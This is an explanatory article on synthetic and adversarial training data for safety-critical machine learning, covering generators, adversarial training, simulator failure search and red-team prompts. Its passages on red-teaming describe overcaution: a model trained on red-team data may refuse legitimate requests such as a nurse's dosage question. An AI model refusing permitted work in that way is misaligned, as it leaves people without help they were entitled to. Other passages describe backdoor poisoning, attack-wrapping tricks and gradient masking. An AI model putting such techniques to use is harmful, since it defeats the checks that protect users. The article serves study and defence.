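# Synthetic and adversarial training data in safety-critical machine learning: risks to assurance and how the data are validated

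## What are synthetic and adversarial training data, and how do they get into training?

Synthetic data come from a simulator, a statistical model or a generative model rather than from recordings of the world. Adversarial data are made deliberately to cause errors. Developers make them to make a model more robust, and attackers make them to corrupt one. Both kinds can enter the training of safety-critical systems, such as cars, medical devices and defence equipment, whose errors can injure people.

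Developers may add synthetic data to training when real examples are scarce. Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data’s Effectiveness* (2025) describes a model that had to tell a target from clutter, such as debris on the seabed, in acoustic images. The defence company's engineers had more than 1,200 real images of clutter but only 28 of the target. Missing a target would be catastrophic, whereas a false alarm would take up some of an operator's time, so the detector needed high recall (the share of real targets that it finds). Twenty-eight images cannot show a target from every angle, over every kind of sediment and through every kind of noise, so the engineers generated another 1,268 target images with 3D software and a generative neural network. Models trained on these synthetic images did far better on synthetic test images than on real ones, so the two kinds of image evidently differed in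 some way that affected the models' performance.

### Why assurance starts with the data

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers usually split their data into three sets. They use only the training data to set the weights. They use validation data to choose between versions of the model and to choose settings such as the score above which an image counts as a detection. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how the model will do on new inputs. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, call the test set verification data. They keep it separate so that an independent team can use it, and they allow it to include cases chosen to demonstrate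 a particular point.

The estimate is only as good as the match between the distribution of the test inputs and that of the inputs in service. The distribution is how often each kind of input, and each combination of features, occurs. A training set and a test set drawn from the same collection share a distribution, including whatever it leaves out, so a model can pass the test and still fail in service. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a dataset of German road signs, which would be no use for a system that drives in Britain.

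A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers specify that it has to work, such as types of road, weather and speeds. Ashmore and colleagues use sets to describe the inputs a model might receive. $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of every input that the model can accept. For grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, $\mathcal{I}$ has $256^{65{,}536}$ members, almost all of them meaningless speckle. $\mathcal{I}$ contains $\mathcal{O}$, the inputs to expect in the intended domain, $\mathcal{F}$, the inputs that arise when another part of the system has failed, and $\mathcal{A}$, the inputs that an attacker might present. An image taken with a fly on the camera lens belongs in $\mathcal{O}$, and one taken through a cracked lens belongs in $\mathcal{F}$. Coverage is how much of what really occurs a dataset represents. Nobody can list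 every input in $\mathcal{O}$, so nobody can compute coverage of it exactly. Synthetic data are appealing partly because developers can use them to represent inputs in these sets that nobody could record, or would want to.

Assurance is confidence that a system meets its safety requirements, justified by evidence that others can examine. Engineers usually present it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a written requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A learned component has no such lines, and its data encode the requirements, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, so the safety case has to address the data directly.

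They ask that a dataset be relevant to the intended domain, complete in its spread of features and combinations, balanced between classes, and accurate in its measurements and labels. Synthetic data can quickly restore balance, as when 1,268 synthetic positives were added to an original 28. Relevance is harder to establish. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues listed it as an open challenge to demonstrate that synthetic data reflect the real domain and not just the quirks of one simulator.

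Fidelity is how closely synthetic data match real data in a stated respect, which may be appearance, statistics or the effect on a given model. The domain gap is the difference between synthetic and real data as it affects a model's behaviour. Synthetic data can look realistic and still have a wide domain gap. Thales explains this using the decision boundary, the line at which a classifier's answer switches from "clutter" to "target". If the synthetic targets are all close to an ideal example, the classifier learns a simple boundary in the wrong place, and a faint or oddly angled real target falls on the wrong side of it.

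### Rendered and simulated scenes

To render a scene, someone models the objects in three dimensions, gives them materials, arranges them, places the lights and specifies a virtual camera. Software then computes how much light of each colour would reach each pixel. To simulate lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, the software computes where each beam would hit a surface. A physics engine can add movement, such as the path of a braking car.

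A simulator can label every pixel without extra work, because it already holds the identity and distance of whatever produced that pixel. In its survey of driving datasets, *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) dates simulated datasets from 2016 and gives cheap, pixel-perfect labels as their main contribution. However, the labels are perfect only for the simulated scene, which may not match the real world. Surfaces may be too clean, sensor noise may be missing, and the simulator has only the objects its builders included. Simulators also contain software bugs, which have affected learned systems in at least one case that Ashmore and colleagues cite.

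Domain randomisation is a common response to the lack of realism in synthetic images. The developer randomly varies the textures, colours, lighting, camera positions and stray objects from image to image, often well beyond what looks natural. Developers hope that real images will fall within the range of variation the model has learned to handle, but the method does not help with factors they forgot to vary.

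Developers of automated driving systems also rebuild scenes from recorded journeys. Techniques such as neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting fit a three-dimensional scene to the camera images from one drive. Software can then render the scene from new positions. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *M4World* that these reconstructions have strong geometry in areas the cameras captured but degrade at unseen viewpoints. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) describes the same problem when a simulated route strays too far from the recorded one.

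### Generative networks: GANs and diffusion models

In the acoustic case rendering was only the first step. Blender, a 3D modelling program, produced approximate objects with some environmental conditions, and a generative adversarial network, or GAN, then changed their look towards that of the real sensor. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns an input $z$, usually random numbers, into a sample, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between them, and in the original form the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

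$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real sample. The discriminator's updates raise the expression by separating real from generated samples, and the generator's updates lower it by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The Wasserstein version, which produced the acoustic images, replaces the probability with a score from a "critic" network. Training the critic widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, under a limit on how steeply the score may change, and training the generator narrows it. In style transfer, the generator starts from a rendered image instead of random numbers. The restyled image keeps the label from the renderer, so a scene rendered with a target remains a positive example as long as the restyling has not removed the target.

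The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to training two networks against each other. GAN output is ordinary synthetic data, not designed to cause errors.

Thales describes three typical defects of the method. Texture tiling occurs when the critic gives too much weight to small patches, so the generator scores well by repeating the same safe scrap of texture and never reproduces the overall style. Over-sharpening occurs because a Wasserstein critic penalizes blur heavily, which leads to hard edges and spurious fine noise. Low-frequency bias occurs because the model learns coarse patterns across the whole image first, so an image can have the right general look but the wrong fine detail. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. A person may overlook all of these defects. But a convolutional network,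 the usual kind for images, behaves roughly like a bank of frequency filters, so a shift in the balance of coarse and fine detail can be enough for it to distinguish a synthetic image from a real one.

Diffusion models work by removing noise. In the common formulation the developer takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion set by the step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

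As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero and noise replaces the image. A network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$, the step and usually a condition such as a caption. To generate an image, software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Thales expects that a diffusion model would have worked better for its acoustic images, since training is more stable and avoids mode collapse, but it did not test one.

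M4World, from the Chinese company Meituan and its academic partners, applies the idea to driving video with matching lidar. The user's inputs include a map, the car's path, the camera positions and a description of the scene, as well as a three-dimensional box, a class, a picture and a short description for each object. Each box is both an instruction to the generator and a label in the resulting data, so the label is wrong whenever the generator fails to follow the instruction. Cheng and colleagues measured how often that happens using a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. According to the model, the requested object was present in 90.6% of checks on generated video and 95.4% of checks on real footage, and it matched its written description in 59.1% and 75.4%. The scores on real footage show that the model makes mistakes, but the lower scores on generated video suggest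 that some of the boxes used to train a detector on such video contain nothing recognisable.

Generators of this type are often called world models when they continue a scene step by step in response to a driver's actions. Long sequences can flicker or drift as small errors build up. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when the generator is steered towards dangerous scenes. The steering maximises a proxy for danger, and the resulting scenes may break the laws of physics or show people behaving unrealistically. A system that performs better on such scenes is not necessarily safer on the road. According to the same survey, unfiltered synthetic scenes can also worsen a model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

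### Generated tables

For tabular data such as hospital records, census returns and bank transactions, a statistical generator estimates how the columns of a real table vary together, then draws new rows from that estimate. Simple generators use the frequencies of a few columns at a time, while more elaborate ones train a GAN or a diffusion model on whole rows. The label, such as a diagnosis, is another column, so the generator produces it with the rest of the row.

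*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) defines what a synthetic table must achieve to replace the original. Let $S$ be the real table, $\tilde S$ the synthetic one and $f$ an analysis that a user wants to run, such as computing the proportion of people in the table who are men born in Paris in 1993. Validity requires $f(S) \approx f(\tilde S)$ for every analysis the synthetic table is meant to support. Privacy requires that an attacker who has $\tilde S$ can hardly tell whether any one person's record was in $S$.

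GANs and diffusion models do not guarantee any particular $f$, so the user cannot normally know which patterns in the original data survived. A weak link between a drug, an age group and a side effect could vanish unnoticed. Adding guarantees can also compromise privacy. Anyone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough simple questions can reconstruct private details for most people in the original table, even if the answers come from a table of invented people. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the number of people in the original table. Differential privacy, which adds measured amounts of noise to hide each individual's contribution, lets the data holder choose how to balance accuracy against privacy, but it does not remove the trade-off.

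Kulynych and colleagues conclude that generated tables suit purposes known in advance. The US Census Bureau could build its 2020 release around specific counts, such as those for drawing electoral districts. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing patient records, is a much worse fit because its users will run analyses that nobody has specified yet.

### Text from language models

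A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so its first stage of training needs no labels beyond the text itself. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two ways of having one language model write text for another. In the generator-driven approach, the model is prompted to write new material, such as a textbook chapter. In source rephrasing, the model rewrites an existing document. Source rephrasing is now done at very large scale. For Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee, the data firm DatologyAI selected good web pages and had models turn them into questions and answers, give them a teaching tone or condense them. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that this produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, with a further trillion in other languages and 800 billion of computer code.

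*It's All Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that limits how much the generator's default tendencies shape the data. It starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and uses two modest models tuned on examples from a much stronger one. For each passage, a program draws random constraints on the type of question, its difficulty, the supposed user and the language. The first model writes a question that fits them. Software then finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the collection, and the second model writes reasoning and an answer from both passages. The pipeline repeats this about a hundred times for each passage.

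Prompting one large model with rotating instructions had produced a narrow range of phrasings. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers would have learned always to answer. Basing answers on real passages reduces errors but doesn't rule them out, and the next model is trained to reproduce any that remain.

People cannot read everything at this volume, so other models do most of the checking. In the pipeline that translates English documents into Indian languages for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a translation is kept if it passes an automatic quality check, either at once or after a rewrite. Human reviewers look at samples to improve the prompts and the checks. Automatic checks can also miss poor text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same NVIDIA family,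 the developers discovered during training that their quality classifiers had been giving high marks to uninformative translated pages, including advertisements and small talk.

### The developer's adversarial data and the attacker's

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Given a model $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an attacker or tester looks for a change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ and $\delta$ stays within an agreed limit. For example, the limit might be that no pixel changes by more than a few levels of brightness. That limit is part of the threat model, the stated set of changes or powers the attacker is assumed to have. A claim of robustness holds only within its threat model, so a model that resists faint pixel noise may still fail when there are stickers on a road sign.

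Developers train on such inputs by attaching the correct label $y$ to the altered image. In adversarial training they generate new ones against the model as it learns, so that each update reduces the worst error within the limit. Ashmore and colleagues note that this looks odd in terms of relevance, because the developer improves a dataset by adding images that would almost never occur in ordinary use. An adversarial example that somebody presents to a finished system is an attack in service and involves no training data.

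In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data to change what a model learns. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. A backdoored model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues classed detecting backdoors as an open challenge and advised developers to take datasets only from trustworthy sources and protect them from tampering in transit. Thales also warns that poisoning in openly available datasets is notoriously hard to detect.

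A perturbed training image looks much the same whether a developer added it to harden the model or an attacker added it to poison the model. Telling the two apart requires provenance, the record of where data came from, what made them and what was done to them. Labelling the image synthetic or adversarial isn't enough, because a developer can compute an adversarial example from a real photograph and an attacker can hide a trigger in a rendered image.

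### Points of entry

Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, uses the most synthetic data. If everything generated for Trinity Large went into its 20-trillion-token training mix, about 40% of that mix was synthetic. NVIDIA's rephrasing of web pages for *Nemotron 3 Nano* added 2.1 trillion tokens, and the models in *It's All Training* were trained entirely on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens of it. Practice has changed quickly. As late as October 2025, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) observed that successful projects typically kept the synthetic share below 20%.

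Whether more synthetic data is better is still in dispute. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixing synthetic with original web text beat synthetic text alone for every prompt tested, largely because the mixture restored ordinary language understanding. *It's All Training* reports that its all-synthetic model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, even after those two had received extra training in answering questions. That comparison did not include a mixture of synthetic and natural text, which might have done better still.

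The maker of a safety-critical product may never handle this stage. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes for its driving system. The model was trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data. A provenance record for such a model would have to cover Gemini as well.

Synthetic data for rare classes usually enter training through augmentation. The simplest form derives new samples from old ones by rotation, reflection or added noise. These changes can produce things that could not exist. Thales allowed rotation because its real images already showed objects at many angles. Augmentation can also use a generative model. Cheng and colleagues did this for trucks hauling large trees, which look like moving hedges from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving logs had yielded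 fewer than five clips of one. They adapted M4World to those clips, generated 500 new ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. The detector's recall on 99 labelled boxes of such trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, and its performance on ordinary traffic barely changed.

That is a striking gain on a small test. Because so few real clips exist, the 99 boxes may well show only a handful of trucks, and the gain would be much weaker evidence if the same clips were also used to adapt the generator. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) gives a more general reason to scrutinize such comparisons. Earlier methods commonly trained a model on synthetic data and then on real data, which gave it twice as many training passes as the baseline trained only on real data. When the baseline received the same number of passes, the benefit of the synthetic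 data became negligible. The paper still reports consistent gains from its own method, with synthetic samples making up less than 2% of the total.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task, needs less data than the initial training, and each example has more influence. *OpenLongTail* (2026) fine-tunes a driving model on synthetic scenes that driving logs rarely contain, and measures the results for work zones, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and complex intersections. Language-model developers fine-tune on solutions, instructions and critiques written by models, and some methods keep only the solutions that pass a correctness check.

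Labels can be synthetic even when the recordings are real. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too slow to run in a car, then uses their output to train smaller "student" models that are fast enough. Another model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the logs of real journeys, and Waymo uses those events to generate examples of better driving for training. Anyone who classified the data only by its sensor recordings would count much of it as real.

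The last entry point is the test set, which is probably the most delicate one for assurance. Tests are supposed to come from outside the system under test, which is the trained model or product being evaluated, with its weights fixed. At Waymo, the simulator both trains the driving model, through rewards and penalties, and tests it, while the Critic helps build evaluation datasets automatically. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. If that foundation model wrongly predicts how cyclists behave in the rain, all three could share the mistake. Waymo has a separate layer in the car that checks planned paths, and the company says no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when driving without a human at the wheel.

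Synthetic data can also resemble a test without containing it. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generated practice questions from the training portions of many public datasets and excluded the test portions. In a trial run, the additional questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but raised the score on the broader MMLU-Pro only from 64.8 to 66.6. The larger gain could reflect a better grasp of science or more familiarity with that style of question, and we can't distinguish the two from the score.

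### Scarcity, danger, privacy and cost

Synthetic data were used for the tree-hauling truck and the 28 acoustic targets because real data were scarce. Collisions and near-misses are also rare in driving logs, and staging more of them would be dangerous. Waymo's world model, which builds on Google DeepMind's video-trained Genie 3, produces camera and lidar data for a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant in the road. Waymo reports billions of miles driven in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million driven autonomously on real roads. Its announcement illustrates the realism of the scenes with clips but gives no error measurements. Armed forces also lack data from places they cannot enter to record it.

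In medicine, the main reason for using synthetic data is privacy. *Synthetic Data* (2022) explains that whoever controls the generator can, in principle, adjust how much private information the output reveals and how closely it resembles the original. *Synthetic Data* (2023) gives the example of England's National Health Service, which has piloted the release of synthetic records of emergency-department visits. Such records usually have a limited role. *A primer on synthetic health data* (2024) recommends them for designing a study or drafting an algorithm before access to the real records is granted, but does not propose them as a full replacement. In defence, the corresponding reason is secrecy, because recordings can reveal tactics and the make-up of a force.

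The argument companies make most readily for synthetic data is that it saves money. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Baidu says that its simulator Apollo World, which it already uses to train its robotaxis, can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, equal to about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver. The comparison assumes that a test car covers some 90 km a day and that a simulated kilometre is worth as much as a real one. Thales, which uses synthetic data, is less sure of the savings. In its experience, generating accurate synthetic data often takes as much effort as training the model, checking the data is if anything harder, and a buyer has no guarantee that the data will suit the purpose.

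## Does training on adversarial data make a system safer, and how is that checked?

Adversarial training usually makes a model harder to fool with the kind of attack used in training. This makes the system around the model safer only if such attacks, or inputs like them, are a real danger in service and the model does not lose more on ordinary inputs than it gains on adversarial ones. Developers measure the gain by attacking the trained model, so they can easily overstate it by using weak attacks.

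### The attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average error, or loss, $L$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The image $x$, with correct label $y$, is drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the threat model $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the adversary may make. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss on that image. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst change. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats,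 ships and trucks, and allow each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written as 8/255.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. PGD starts from a random point within the limit, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has gone too far:

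$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ denotes the pulling back and $\alpha$ the step size. A common choice is ten steps of 2/255 each. The training software then computes the loss on the attacked image, using the original label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the next batch of images, it computes new attacks against the updated model, because examples computed against the old weights are much less effective.

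A linear classifier with weights $(2, -1)$ gives the input $(1, 0.5)$ a score of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If the input belongs to the positive class, the classification is correct while the score stays above zero, so the margin is 1.5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 does the most damage by lowering the first feature and raising the second, which gives $(0.8, 0.7)$ and a score of 0.9. The margin falls by the limit on each change times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. At a limit of 0.5 the margin is zero, and at 0.6 the score is $1.5 - 1.8 = -0.3$, so the classifier assigns the input to the wrong class.

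One training update on that last attacked input, $(0.4, 1.1)$, with logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, adds 0.574 times the input to the weights, which become roughly $(2.23, -0.37)$. The worst-case score within the same limit rises from $-0.3$ to about 0.49. Most of the change is in the second weight, whose magnitude falls by almost two-thirds. The classifier now relies less on a feature that an attacker could exploit, even if that feature was useful on ordinary data.

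Mądry and colleagues hoped for a guarantee, since a model with a small loss under every allowed change would by definition resist every allowed attack. To test whether PGD came close to the true maximum, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of attacked images correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, now uses stronger attacks, and a network from the paper scores 44.04% against them. The conjecture has therefore held up fairly well for that network, but this isn't a proof. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an approximate attack finds a loss no greater than the true worst case, so the training minimises a lower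 bound on the worst-case loss.

### What the robustness costs

The most predictable drawback of adversarial training is the extra compute it requires. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the compute for each training iteration by nine.

The loss of accuracy on clean (unattacked) images is harder to see, because papers on robust models rarely report what the same network would have scored without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the gap was 8.52 points with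 a limit of 4/255. About half of all the matches used a related architecture rather than the same one, but the 41 exact matches for the main CIFAR-10 setting gave a similar gap of 7.92 points.

A gap of 7.59 points means about 76 more errors in every thousand ordinary images. For a safety-critical product that could be a very bad trade, since the higher error rate would apply to every journey or scan, while the benefit appears only under attack. The gap is smaller for the newest networks. RobustBench's top entry classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network listed alongside it. But that comparison favors the robust network, which is larger and had 300 million additional training images.

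Developers can also choose the balance between accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack. A widely used loss function called TRADES has a setting, $\beta$, that controls how much weight training gives to consistency under attack. Raising $\beta$ can reduce both kinds of accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and accuracy under attack fell from 71.22% to 70.69%, with a peak of 71.31% at $\beta = 3$.

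Adversarially trained models also overfit. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images declines as training continues, while training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays steady. A developer who monitors only training loss and clean accuracy would miss the decline. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting as a known weakness of adversarial training.

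Catastrophic overfitting is more abrupt, and comes from training on an attack that is too simple. The model learns to resist one large step, but several small steps can still reach a harmful point nearby. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training on a one-step attack with training on ten-step PGD, using CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the one-step method was almost as good, with 22.68% accuracy under attack against 23.78%. At 32/255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the ten-step method kept 4.13%. Both accuracies at 32/255 are too low for a product, but the one-step method's results at smaller limits gave little sign that it would collapse.

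### Generated images and the CIFAR-10 record

Robust models need more training data than ordinary ones, and much of the recent progress has come from synthetic data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous record, after training on images from a newer, better diffusion model. A year later, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with 300 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the generator and found that poorer images gave less benefit for the same amount of compute.

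These records mix several changes at once, because the networks grew along with the datasets. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained one architecture, a vision transformer, for the same number of passes on different mixtures of the real training images and 50 million generated ones, then measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
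|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The real images hardly mattered once there were enough synthetic ones. Transformers overfit badly on small datasets, so the first row probably exaggerates what other networks would gain. It is still odd that a generator can add so much when it learned only from the same real images, as in Wang and colleagues' recipe. One plausible explanation is that the generated images fill in the space between the real ones, making it harder for the classifier to memorise individual pictures and their attacked versions. Generated images can't add a kind of cat that the original photographs lacked, so although these results are good evidence about robustness within CIFAR-10, they reveal little about how well the training data cover the real world.

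Bartoldson and colleagues' network currently ranks first on RobustBench, at 73.71%. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for a larger transformer trained for much longer, which seems to be the highest unrefuted result for a network without random elements. They measured this themselves, and the leaderboard doesn't list it. Huang and colleagues, who also trained the classifier to imitate a diffusion model's internal features, reached 72.03% with a smaller transformer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised defence, a type that is much harder to attack properly and that RobustBench does not accept.

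The record has risen by only a few points since 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect it to level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study they also ran, people gave about 10% of attacked images a label other than the original, because the attack had changed those images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model trained to give the original label for such images would be learning an error, so even a seemingly harmless limit of 8/255 doesn't guarantee that a developer's adversarial data are correctly labelled.

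### Searching a simulator for failures

Developers of driving systems can apply the same idea to whole situations. A simulated scene has settings $z$, such as a pedestrian's speed, when the pedestrian steps into the road and the grip of the surface. A program runs the scene, scores the outcome (for instance, by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian) and uses the score to choose the next settings, until it finds some that make the driving system fail. The developer then adds those failures to the training data, or trains the driving model by running it in those scenes.

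An unrestricted search tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid. Take a car at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s². It travels 7 metres before braking and $14^2/(2\times 7) = 14$ metres while braking, so it needs 21 metres to stop. A search that is free to place the pedestrian will put her 10 metres ahead. Training on that scene can teach the car little except to crawl past every parked van. Developers can instead search for settings that maximise

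$$\text{severity}(z) + \lambda \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is an estimate of how probable the settings are in real traffic and $\lambda$ controls how much that counts. The search is then only as good as the estimate. It will also exploit faults in the simulator, since a pedestrian who flickers out of existence for a few frames is a very efficient way to cause a collision.

Adding failure cases to the training data, even realistic ones, changes the frequencies from which the model learns. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 on real roads contains a person about to step out, and that the developer raises the share in training to one in ten. The camera then detects an ambiguous shape that is 20 times as likely to appear when such a person is present as when there is none. On the road, the odds that the person is there are $20 \times 1/999$, a probability of about 2%. In the training data, they are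 $20 \times 1/9$, a probability of about 69%. A model that has learned the training frequencies will brake hard for shapes that are rarely a person about to step out, and the car may be hit from behind.

The developer can correct for this by weighting each example by its real frequency divided by its training frequency. The weights are then 0.01 for the dangerous scenes and 1.11 for the others, which removes most of the emphasis that the search was supposed to add. The developer can instead keep the emphasis and afterwards recalibrate the model's probabilities on data with natural frequencies. Small additions may do little harm even without correction, as Cheng and colleagues found with their tree-hauling trucks.

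Once the developer has trained the model on a failure found by the search, that scene is no longer an independent test. A pass shows only that the model can learn the scene. Running the search again on the retrained model is a better test, but it favours the model if the search always explores the same settings in the same way. If the search finds no failures, the system may have improved, or the remaining failures may lie outside the settings the search covers. A safety case that relies on the result needs scenes that played no part in training, preferably from a different search method and a different team, and a record of which scenes were used for training and which for testing.

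### Red-team prompts

For language models, adversarial data are mostly red-team prompts, which testers or programs write to get answers the model should withhold. The developer pairs each prompt with a safe answer and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Text has no obvious counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. An attacker can translate a request or wrap it in a story, changing the text greatly while keeping its meaning, so in practice the threat model is often just the list of tricks the red team thought of.

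*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against diverse attacks a standard but flawed defence. It cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 production AI systems. It also reports that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. If a safeguard that an amateur could once defeat in ten minutes now takes a specialist days, security has improved, but this is weak evidence that the system will never give a dangerous answer.

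*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives more controlled evidence, from language models that classify text, for example as spam or legitimate, rather than chat. The target was to cut the success rate of attacks to 10% or less, and keep it there at the next measurement, without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Models trained against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to insert, could reach the target, and larger models did so with less computation relative to their pre-training. No model of any size reached it after training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens. It is unclear how far these results apply to chat models, which can fail in many more ways than a spam filter.

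Red-team data distort frequencies too. A model trained on many red-team prompts may learn to refuse prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of morphine uses nearly the same words as someone who means to misuse it, and a refusal could delay treatment. The training set therefore needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and the test must count wrongful refusals as errors.

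The test prompts also have to differ from the training prompts in more than wording. If a developer tests on a random tenth of the red team's prompts and trains on the rest, the two sets will share templates and tricks, and the model may score well because it recognizes the templates. Holding back a whole technique from training, such as every prompt that hides a request in computer code, gives a better idea of how the model would respond to something new.

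### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, because another attack might succeed where the tested one failed. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained model. The model correctly classified 58% of the images under a simple PGD attack, and two better-tuned attacks reduced that to 52%.

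The difference can be far larger when a defence interferes with the attacker's search, which is called gradient masking. For example, somebody could add a step to the linear classifier that hides the score and reports only "positive" or "negative". Tiny changes to the input would then almost never change the output, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and PGD would have no direction to follow. The classifier would appear to withstand an attack of 0.6 per feature, but it would still misclassify $(0.4, 1.1)$, and an attacker could find that input by guessing or by computing it on a copy without the extra step. Random noise inside a network, or layers with very steep or flat responses, can hide the gradient in less obvious ways.

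A model is probably masking its gradients if it fails any of three checks. A single-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, and an attack that uses only the model's outputs should not beat one that uses its gradients. If the tester removes the limit on the size of the change, accuracy should drop to zero, since the attacker could then replace the image with a different one.

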